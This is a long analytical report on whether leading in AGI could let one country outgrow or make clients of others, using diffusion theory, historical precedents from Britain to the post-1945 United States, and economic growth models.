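In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review of the book in the journal *Asia Policy*, five scholars mostly accepted that earlier writers had paid too little attention to diffusion (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Drezner mainly objected that Ding can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, and that the book is "devoid of politics". Ding answered that researchers can spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many different classes of patents mention them. He largely agreed about the politics, and suggested that governments neglect diffusion because its benefits are spread thinly, while support for a single industry has obvious winners.

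Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen objected that Ding seems to judge a country's training institutions by whether diffusion later occurred. Ding conceded that he hadn't specified what makes these institutions effective, and that their form had changed from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. In his view, they had always served to widen the pool of engineers. His answer is a reasonable defence of the history, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting who would gain most from AGI.

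David Kang thought Japan had been too small to catch up. Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its GDP per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP 71%. Those two figures can't be on the same scale, since Ding also says Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and half the people at 85% of the income would produce a little over 40% of the GDP. The 71% presumably reflects the very strong yen of the time. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States is weaker evidence for diffusion theory.

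Wei and Solingen also asked whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could hold back a country's own adoption. Ding did not address this question in his reply, though it is the one that matters most for this report. His theory explains which great power ends up richest but barely covers whether the others come to depend on it.

### What AGI would do to the diffusion theory

Past technologies spread slowly. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries over two centuries. The lags have shortened, especially in developing economies, but those economies still use new technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones. Ding expected no significant productivity gains from AI before 2030.

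Wei and Solingen wondered whether AI was a special case because it replaces workers. AGI certainly would be, since it could do the engineering work whose scarcity is central to Ding's theory. A clinic in Peru that wanted to reorganise its records wouldn't have to wait for Peru to train more programmers. Adoption would still take time, because managers would have to trust the results and somebody would have to build the power stations, but it might take years instead of decades.

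Faster adoption would help followers catch up in income but could also make them more dependent. If a foreign supplier becomes hostile, a country keeps the engineers it has trained but loses the engineering work it rents from an American data centre. A country that used AGI instead of slowly building its own skills would get the benefits of diffusion without the independence that used to come with them.

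Ding thinks American controls on AI chips repeat the mistake of leading-sector theory because they aim to monopolise innovation. He may be underrating the controls, since restricting compute also slows other countries' adoption of AI. Britain had no comparable way to limit how many steam engines France used.

### Britain could not keep its machines at home

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. A 1719 law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and workers abroad who ignored an order to return could lose their property in Britain. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery and even of plans and models. Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1824 and the machinery export ban in 1843, by which time both had failed.

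Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, sailed for New York in 1789 disguised as a farm worker, then built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was making textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825. By 1900, according to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, the United States made about 24% of the world's manufactured goods and Britain about 19%.

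The countries that industrialised after Britain bought British machines and borrowed British money, but Britain could not dictate their policies. Britain depended on them too, and the American South could not use that dependence to dictate British policy during the Civil War. In 1860 the South supplied more than three-quarters of Lancashire's cotton, and when the war began, Confederate leaders expected the shortage to force Britain to recognise them. Mills closed and hundreds of thousands of people lost work, but Britain stayed neutral and bought more cotton from India and Egypt.

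Germany's later lead in synthetic dyes is closer to the case of AGI, because other countries relied on a continuing supply. German firms made well over 80% of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913. The First World War cut off most of the supply, and British and American textile makers ran short within months. Both countries then built their own industries, with the help of confiscated German patents, which reduced Germany's share to about half by the mid-1920s. Britain and the United States had been very sensitive to a cut-off but only moderately vulnerable to one.

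Slater could memorise the design of a spinning machine, but nobody can memorise an AGI's parameters. The leader could also sell what AGI produces without letting the model leave the country, which Britain could never do with engineering skill. But a thief who copied the parameters would have a perfect working version at once, provided he had enough chips to run it, whereas Slater had to rebuild his machines piece by piece. The short lag between American and Chinese models suggests that know-how, at least, still spreads between countries.

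### India lost its market and its government

Manufacturing figures show the scale of the Great Divergence between Europe and Asia. Bairoch estimated that India produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 2% in 1900, while Britain's share rose from about 2% in 1750 to a peak of about 23% in 1880. Tom Davidson uses Britain's rising share of world output as a precedent for AGI. Historians disagree about the causes of the divergence. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then overcame its resource limits through conveniently located coal and land in the Americas. Other historians date the gap earlier and give more weight to British wages and skills.

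Machinery alone would have badly damaged India's textile industry. An Indian hand spinner needed about 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while the best British machines of 1825 needed about 135 hours of labour. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson (2008) estimate that imports rose from about 4% of India's cloth market in the early 1830s to 58% around 1880. They attribute part of the industry's earlier decline to the collapse of the Mughal empire, which hurt farming and raised food prices and therefore wages. Ottoman weavers also lost much of their home market to British cloth, although Britain never conquered Turkey.

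When cheap British cloth arrived, Indians couldn't impose a tariff on it because they were already under British rule. The East India Company had won control of Bengal in 1757, before Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, so Britain's industrial lead can't explain how that rule began. British officials kept the duties on imported cloth low and abolished them in 1882 under pressure from Lancashire. When they restored the duties for revenue in the 1890s, they also placed a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills.

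India was subordinate to Britain, but it did not rely heavily on British cloth in the way a country could rely on AGI. Cloth that Indians already owned would remain usable if relations with Britain broke down, and millions of Indians could still spin and weave. Gandhi could therefore ask Indians to boycott foreign cloth in the 1920s, although doing so meant some discomfort. A country would find it much harder to boycott AGI after its hospitals and tax offices had been rebuilt around it.

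### Influence without conquest

In "The Imperialism of Free Trade" (1953), the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that Britain had an informal empire beyond its colonies, in places such as Latin America, where loans, trade and occasional naval pressure gave it influence without the expense of governing them. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". If they were right, there is a precedent for making client states mainly by economic means.

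D. C. M. Platt, another historian of British trade, replied that the British government rarely intervened on behalf of its merchants and that Latin America bought little from Britain until late in the century. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as control. A government that keeps paying its debts so that it can borrow again is under economic pressure, but so are most governments that borrow.

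Argentina fits the thesis best. British investors owned most of its railways, and Britain bought nearly all its chilled beef exports. In 1932 Britain gave preference to farmers in its empire, and the next year Argentina signed the Roca–Runciman pact because it was afraid of losing the beef trade. Under the pact, Argentina cut tariffs on British goods, kept British coal duty-free and promised British companies "benevolent treatment". Many Argentines considered the pact a humiliation.

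By 1933 Britain was no longer the technological leader, so its leverage over Argentina came from being a customer that Argentina couldn't replace. That leverage didn't last, and Argentina nationalised the railways in 1948. A country with AGI might have both kinds of leverage, since it could cut off other countries' access to its models and shut their goods out of a very large market.

### The United States after 1945

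The United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed the American design to Moscow. Congress barred the sharing of nuclear weapons information with Britain, which had worked on the wartime project, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

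America's four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons gave it surprisingly little control over other countries. It did not keep communist governments out of eastern Europe or deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. One reason is that no other country's economy depended on American bombs, so Washington could withhold only protection, which its allies did come to rely on. Commercial AGI would give its owner much more to withhold. Still, the monopoly's short duration is a warning to any government that expects to keep an important technology secret for long, especially when its rival knows the technology is possible.

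The Marshall Plan of 1948 to 1952 sent about $13 billion to western Europe, which badly needed dollars for food, fuel and machinery. The United States sometimes used that need as leverage. In December 1948 it suspended aid intended for the Dutch East Indies, where the Netherlands was fighting an independence movement, and American politicians threatened to stop aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch recognised Indonesia's independence a year later. Indonesian resistance was a major cause, but the economic threat also helped change one of an ally's main policies.

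Mostly, though, the aid made Europe less dependent. American officials wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, and they paid for European managers to tour American factories and learn how they worked. J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded in 1993 that the money was too little to have rebuilt Europe by itself, and that it mattered more for the market-friendly policies it encouraged. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that income per person rose from 48% of the American level in 1950 to 68% in 1973 in western Europe, and from 20% to 69% in Japan. Europeans kept the factories and the skills when the grants ended, but a government that received free access to AGI for five years might have little left once that access ended.

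Catching up did not protect allies from every kind of pressure. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, the American government blocked financial help for the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, which it did within weeks. Britain was a rich nuclear power, but it needed dollars immediately and had nowhere else to get them.

In the Siberian pipeline dispute, by contrast, European governments resisted American control over technology. European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to western Europe, and some of that equipment used American technology. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to deliver it. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, opposed the ban, and the British and French governments ordered their firms to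 honour the contracts. West Germany and Italy also refused to support the ban. Reagan lifted it in November, and the gas began to arrive in 1984.

America's leverage was weak in 1982 because much of the technology was already abroad. A French company held a licence to make the turbine rotors that the pipeline needed, and Washington could punish the company but couldn't take back the knowledge. Four large allies also resisted at once. If AGI ran in American data centres, the US government could end the service, as it did with two models in June 2026, and the French government couldn't order it restored.

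### Which followers caught up?

Maddison's estimates roughly show which countries kept up with Britain during its century of leadership, though the figures for 1820 are particularly uncertain.

| Country | Income per person in 1820 (Britain = 100) | Income per person in 1913 (Britain = 100) | Who controlled trade policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74 | 108 | Its own government |
| Germany | 63 | 74 | Its own governments |
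| Japan | 39 | 28 | Its own government, within treaty limits from 1858 to 1911 |
| China | 35 | 11 | Its own government, within treaty limits from 1842 |
| India | 31 | 14 | Britain |

The countries that governed themselves freely did best, but they were also the richest to begin with. A country strong enough to resist conquest probably has other advantages that help it industrialise, so these few cases can't show how much of the difference conquest caused.

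Japan and China are a more useful comparison, because foreign powers forced both to accept low tariffs but conquered neither outright in this period. Japan's income per person roughly doubled between 1820 and 1913, while China's fell slightly. Institutions explain this difference better than conquest does. After 1868, Japan's new government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and founded technical schools, much as Ding would recommend. By 1933, Japan exported more cotton cloth than Britain.

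Access to machines was not enough to make other countries as productive. Gregory Clark, in "Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?" (1987), found that around 1910 one cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan, although mills everywhere could buy similar machinery. AGI might narrow such a gap if it could both design the equipment and manage the mill, but it might not if the trouble lay in courts, power supplies or politics.

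Conquest explains why some countries were subordinate to the leading industrial power better than it explains why they were poor. Canada and India both belonged to the British Empire when Britain led the world in industry, but only Canada had won the right to run its own domestic affairs. When Canada raised tariffs on manufactured goods in 1859, Sheffield's manufacturers complained to London without success. India's British rulers, by contrast, set its tariffs to suit Lancashire's manufacturers.

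Industrial technology made later conquests and forced treaties easier. British steamships towed warships up Chinese rivers in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, after which China had to open its ports and accept limits on its tariffs. Most of the countries that lost control of their main policies lost it through military force. Of the countries discussed here, Argentina comes closest to having fallen under a leading country's influence through trade and investment alone, but that influence covered tariffs and railways more than war and peace.

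## Would AGI let the leading economy outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson, who studies AI and growth at the research organisation Forethought, thinks a country leading in AGI might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Britain at its height, around 1870, produced only about 9%, by Angus Maddison's estimate. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is the most developed argument that AGI could give one country such a lead, though he calls it speculative. The argument requires growth to keep accelerating after AGI, which most economists doubt would happen.

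### Growth that speeds up

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage every year, doubling their output about every 30 years. Economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at 2% a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

Growth hasn't sped up partly because companies can use their profits to build more machines but not more workers, and each extra machine adds less without extra workers to run it. AGI combined with capable robots would remove this limit. A country could use its output to build chips and robots. These would produce more output, and part of that would go into building more of them. Some of these machines could also do research to improve the next generation. Davidson's argument includes physical labour,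 so AGI confined to data centres would not set off the whole process.

This loop might make growth accelerate, or growth might settle at a higher rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when it would accelerate. In their model, output is A × K^β, where K is the stock of machines, A is the level of technology and β measures how much output rises when the machines multiply. Growth accelerates if β and the returns to research add up to more than 1. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and they put its returns in the American economy at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. If doubling all the machines doubled output, β would be 1. Shortages of land or energy could lower it somewhat and growth would still accelerate.

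Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy that doubles in size then grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01, two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 initially grow at 2% and 1% a year.

| Year | Output of larger country | Output of smaller country | Ratio |
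|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the larger country's output becomes infinite, which can't happen, so this is only a toy model. It also leaves out trade, copying and shortages of any particular input. If an economy's size had a weaker effect on its growth rate, growth would still accelerate, but the gap would open more slowly. The smaller country never gets poorer. It nearly doubles its output in 49 years and is always exactly 50 years behind the larger one.

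Davidson also makes a calculation that does not involve infinite output. If two countries' economies both grow at 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both follow the same path, and growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years. The leader is still 14 years ahead, but output now doubles seven times in 14 years, so its economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

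A shorter lead requires much faster growth. A country one year ahead would need to double its output about every eight weeks to become a hundred times as large as its follower. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but those limits are far off.

Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single company that briefly has a monopoly on frontier AI. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before rivals catch up. The world's stock is about $400 trillion. To exceed that, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because its AI might be well beyond AGI by then, but he still considers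 the outcome unlikely.

### Why the leader would need half the world

Countries trade with each other, so Davidson treats the trading bloc as the unit that grows. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had AGI and the United States refused to trade, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can refuse to trade and still expect to outgrow the rest.

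Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. He applies the increase to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, because multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give 200%. That ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, which gives the United States 73% of world output.

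Davidson's arithmetic is fine, but the British precedent is weak. He attributes the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output to the industrial revolution, but his figures run from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and the industrial revolution began only in the later eighteenth century. Maddison's estimates are about 3% for 1700 and 9% for 1870, and part of that increase came from Britain's population growing faster than the world's. A threefold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would bring America's share to exactly half. It is also much easier for a country to go from 1% to 8% than from a quarter to three quarters, since reaching three quarters requires nearly every other country to fall behind. Whether America could pass half depends on how AGI affects growth, and British history is weak evidence about that.

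A bloc could start with a majority instead. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5% of world output, so losing Australia alone would end the majority. These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences between countries, the American share is only about 15% and the bloc's is under 40%. The adjusted figures are arguably more relevant, because the argument is about how much an economy can physically build.

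Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and America would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would do great economic damage. He imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere, in which case a leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that the leader might consider lasting dominance worth a few weeks of slower growth.

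This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its former size while the others fell to half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. The others could also lose a larger share than the leader if they had come to rely on its AGI. The loss would be brief only if growth were already extremely fast. At 5% growth a year, an economy that lost two thirds of its output would need more than 20 years to recover.

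Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow them only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent the copying.

The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, then in Davidson's model 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that members might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country would face less of this risk because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

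The reply about governments is convincing for a single country, but no single country produces half of world output. Only a bloc does today, and the objection applies to blocs. Japan, which produces about 4% of world output, would have good reason to ask whether it would survive a second round.

### Seizing resources in space

Davidson argues that a country could outgrow the rest of the world by taking resources that nobody yet owns, above all sunlight in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that captured all of it might increase its output about a billionfold if raw materials were not a constraint.

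In the more ambitious of the argument's two versions, a country with perhaps 60% of world output takes more than 90% of the solar system's energy, because the first to arrive can take nearly everything. Davidson isn't sure that space would work this way. Other countries might anticipate this and insist on shares proportional to their economies, in which case the leader would get 60% of the resources and gain no relative advantage.

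In the second version, the leader only needs to claim space resources in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose its far more advanced technology has temporarily raised that share to 90%. Technology eventually approaches its limits, and the others catch up. But if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, those resources would make its temporary lead permanent.

Both versions need robots, cheap launches and a very large industry in orbit, so AGI alone would be far from enough. They also need other governments not to intervene. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, although American law has let companies own what they mine there since 2015. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis, but a race for the solar system seems likely to provoke them.

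### Why growth might stay modest

Many economists think AI will speed up growth only gradually, because the tasks it can't do will hold back the rest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call these tasks weak links. They treat every task in the economy as essential, so an unlimited amount of one can't make up for the absence of another. For example, a building firm that could get unlimited architectural work for free would still need bricklayers.

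Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs. Total output then rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. They set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.3, meaning that tasks are poor substitutes. With these values, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. This is roughly the case of AGI without robots, and a one-time gain of that size would not let any country outgrow the rest of the world.

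The result is sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. The formula also holds everything else fixed, so displaced lawyers do not retrain as electricians and AI does not invent better robots. Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar calculation in which machines take over 90% of tasks, σ is 0.5, and all the freed labour and capital move to the remaining 10%. Output rises a hundredfold. Without that movement it would rise only tenfold, so the gain depends a good deal on how readily people and equipment can switch to other work.

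Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with AI doing some of the research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. So even weak links allow explosive growth if machines eventually replace all of them. These dates call for caution, partly because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic.

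The debate is partly about which weak links would still limit growth. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. AGI would presumably decide that too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the machines' work is the final bottleneck, and that essential human oversight could hold back an economy even if it made up only 1% of the work and AI did the rest. But how much checking people require is partly a choice, and a country willing to check less might grow faster, at some risk.

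Physical production is a harder bottleneck to remove, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30% in a year. Energy use could increase about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They also note that China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with single years near 15%, so 30% would be about double the rate in China's fastest years. But China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere, which the whole world can't do at once.

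Regulation could also slow growth, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge to approve what AI does. Erdil and Besiroglu think rules are unlikely to hold growth to historical rates for decades, because governments everywhere would have to keep them in place despite enormous rewards for relaxing them. The relative size of economies may depend more on how rules differ between countries than on how strict they are overall. If Europe regulated AGI tightly and America did not, Europe would fall behind even if nobody withheld anything from it.

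People may also keep wanting work done by other people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need humans for decades include running a kindergarten, comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night and playing professional sport. As machines make other things cheap, a growing share of spending would go to services like these, and growth would slow towards the rate at which people get better at them. Erdil and Besiroglu give this objection little weight because they doubt that it fully accounts for AI that could flexibly replace people across most kinds of work. If the objection is right, continued demand for human work would limit the leader's advantage in particular. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if human attention became the scarce resource, other countries would have most of it.

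### How much faster?

By late 2026 AI had not made growth explosive anywhere. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported. He also saw signs of higher productivity, but thought them small and debatable. In December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 2026 growth of 2.5% in the United States and 3.2% worldwide (中财网, *经合组织预测AI热潮将驱动全球经济明年加速*, 2026), so the country with the best AI was expected to grow more slowly than the world average. Impressive models can therefore coexist with ordinary growth, though this doesn't refute predictions about AGI.

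Growth forecasts vary widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other experts to forecast US growth, and the typical answer was 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. The 69 economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so they had not seen most of the advances made in 2026. But newer models might not have changed their minds much, because the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

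In September 2026, the economists Moll and Imas, who described themselves as extremely bullish on AI, called growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and suggested 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). People who build AI tend to expect faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and cite Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to prepare for economies that double in the 2030s.

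In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the American research organisation RAND compared two possible futures for an advanced economy. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions about AI. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, and growth averages 2.0% a year. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers entirely, and growth averages 5.8%, with a median of 4.6%. By 2045 the Agent World economy is on average 3.55 times as large as the Tool World one. A few runs with enormous growth raise that average. Steady growth of 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years would make the economy only about twice as large.

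Sytsma intends his numbers as an upper bound on the benefits. He assumes that AI agents are safe, are at least as productive as people and cause no costly disruption. Some of his ranges for their abilities are guesses. The two most important factors were how much the economy invested in compute and how many agents each unit of compute could run. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew more slowly because it had too little compute and its agents weren't much better than people.

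Robin Hanson's 2001 model predicts far faster growth. Machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and later do most jobs. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to roughly 40%, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, or about 45%, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The economy then grows about as fast as computing capacity improves. Growth stays at the new rate once the change is complete, so two countries that had both made the change would keep their relative sizes, and the leader's advantage would come entirely from its head start.

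Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. One of their arguments for such growth requires no technological progress. They estimated that the computing power to match one human worker might cost about $15,000, and calculated that an economy investing a fifth of its output could then build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the human brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the argument fails at those prices, though computing keeps getting cheaper. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned against confidence in that number.

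These estimates lead to very different conclusions about whether one country could reach half of world output. Suppose only one country has AGI and it starts with a quarter of the world economy, while all other countries keep growing at 3% a year. The table shows how long that country would take to reach half if it sustained each growth rate.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Years from a quarter to half of world output |
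|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | About 230 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | About 55–115 |
| Sytsma's median for Agent World | 4.6% | About 70 |
| Amodei, quoted by Moll and Imas | 10–15% | About 10–17 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | About 5 |
| Hanson's model | 40% | About 4 |

At the growth rates most economists expect, no plausible monopoly on AGI would last long enough for the leading economy to produce half of world output. At 30% or more, a head start of a few years would be enough, though reaching 99% would take around 20 years even at Hanson's rate unless growth kept accelerating. The first row probably understates how fast a lone leader could grow, since the economists were not asked to imagine that only America had the technology.

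*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. That seems right, and robotics is probably the most important bottleneck. An economy where AGI can design anything but has to wait for people to build it belongs near the top of the table, at least at first. If robots can build more robots quickly, the lower rows become much more plausible.

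### Falling behind without depending

By year 49 of Davidson's toy model, one country's economy is 51 times as large as its neighbour's. The smaller country still doesn't depend on the larger one, because the two have never traded.

This isn't just a quirk of the model, because the policies that would widen the gap most would also tend to keep other countries from relying on the leader. A leader trying to outgrow the world would keep its technology at home and trade less, so other countries would have little to lose if it cut them off. A leader that wanted them to rely on it would sell them AGI, which would help them grow. If a country rented its AI workers from the leader and did as well as Sytsma's average Agent World economy, by 2045 it would be 3.55 times as rich as it would have been with AI tools alone. It would also be much closer to the leader, but about 70% of its output would depend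 on the rented workers.

Economic size would still bring some influence. A country that produced most of the world's output would be the main customer of almost every country it still traded with, as Britain was for Argentine beef, and it could afford far more weapons than anyone else. But size doesn't automatically turn other countries into client states. The American economy is already more than ten times as large as Russia's, yet the United States does not control Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

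Countries could also come to depend on AGI without any explosion in growth. Electricity costs a rich country only about 2% of its GDP, yet most of its economy would stop without it. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, making cognitive work infinitely productive adds less than a fifth to output, but because every task is essential, losing that work altogether would bring output to zero until people could take it over again. Weak links are the economists' main reason for expecting modest growth, but they are also a reason to worry about a foreign supplier cutting off access.

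## How long could the first country keep its lead?

At the growth rates most economists expect, one country would need a lead of many decades to reach half of world output. In late 2026, the United States led in AI models by only months. A short lead also weakens the claim that other countries would rely on the leader, because a country that can soon get something nearly as good has less to fear from being cut off. The outcome therefore depends largely on how AI capability spreads to other countries, and on whether AGI would change that.

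### How AI capability gets out

The cheapest way to catch up is to read published research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and anyone with enough chips could build one. American companies have since become much more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. But secrecy protects a lead only if other developers also keep their methods secret, and DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published detailed accounts of theirs.

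Rivals can learn from a product even if its maker publishes nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing it used. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that the announcement alone made similar models much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A company can slow this kind of copying by keeping its best models to itself, but it gives up the revenue they would have earned. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had three unreleased models, the newest of them well ahead of anything it sold.

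Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Imitating good answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese developers a year later. Companies can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer may ask and hide their models' reasoning, but they can't stop distillation altogether while they sell to the public, because customers are paying for the answers. A distilled model usually remains somewhat worse than the original, so a country that relied on distillation alone would stay behind.

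Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the finished model, and the leading country can prevent this only for its own companies. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. But even at half a byte per parameter, one copy would need 1.4 terabytes of fast memory. A country with few chips could download Kimi-K3 and still be unable to offer it to many people.

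Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. The American lead therefore depends partly on people who could leave. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89%. Washington could forbid researchers to leave, as Britain did with its mechanics, but that would make it harder to recruit foreigners. It would also have to change the habits of workers in California, where the law lets employees join a competitor.

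Thieves can take a model's parameters or the methods behind it. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the parameters for anyone to download. Developers can protect parameters by storing them in a few secure places and giving fewer people access. Methods are harder to guard, since an important one might fit on a page. Davidson thinks spies and hackers are hard to block, but guesses that they account for only a small share of the technology's spread and that selling products and publishing results matter more.

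Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop other researchers from having the same idea. On the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot, also Chinese, presented its own reasoning model. Both companies had the example of OpenAI's o1 to start from, but they found ways to build such a model without OpenAI's method. Independent discovery requires many experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow it.

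A developer with little compute may also miss some discoveries. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a training method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. Researchers with only enough compute for the small run might well discard the method.

### How far behind the followers were

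The best measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

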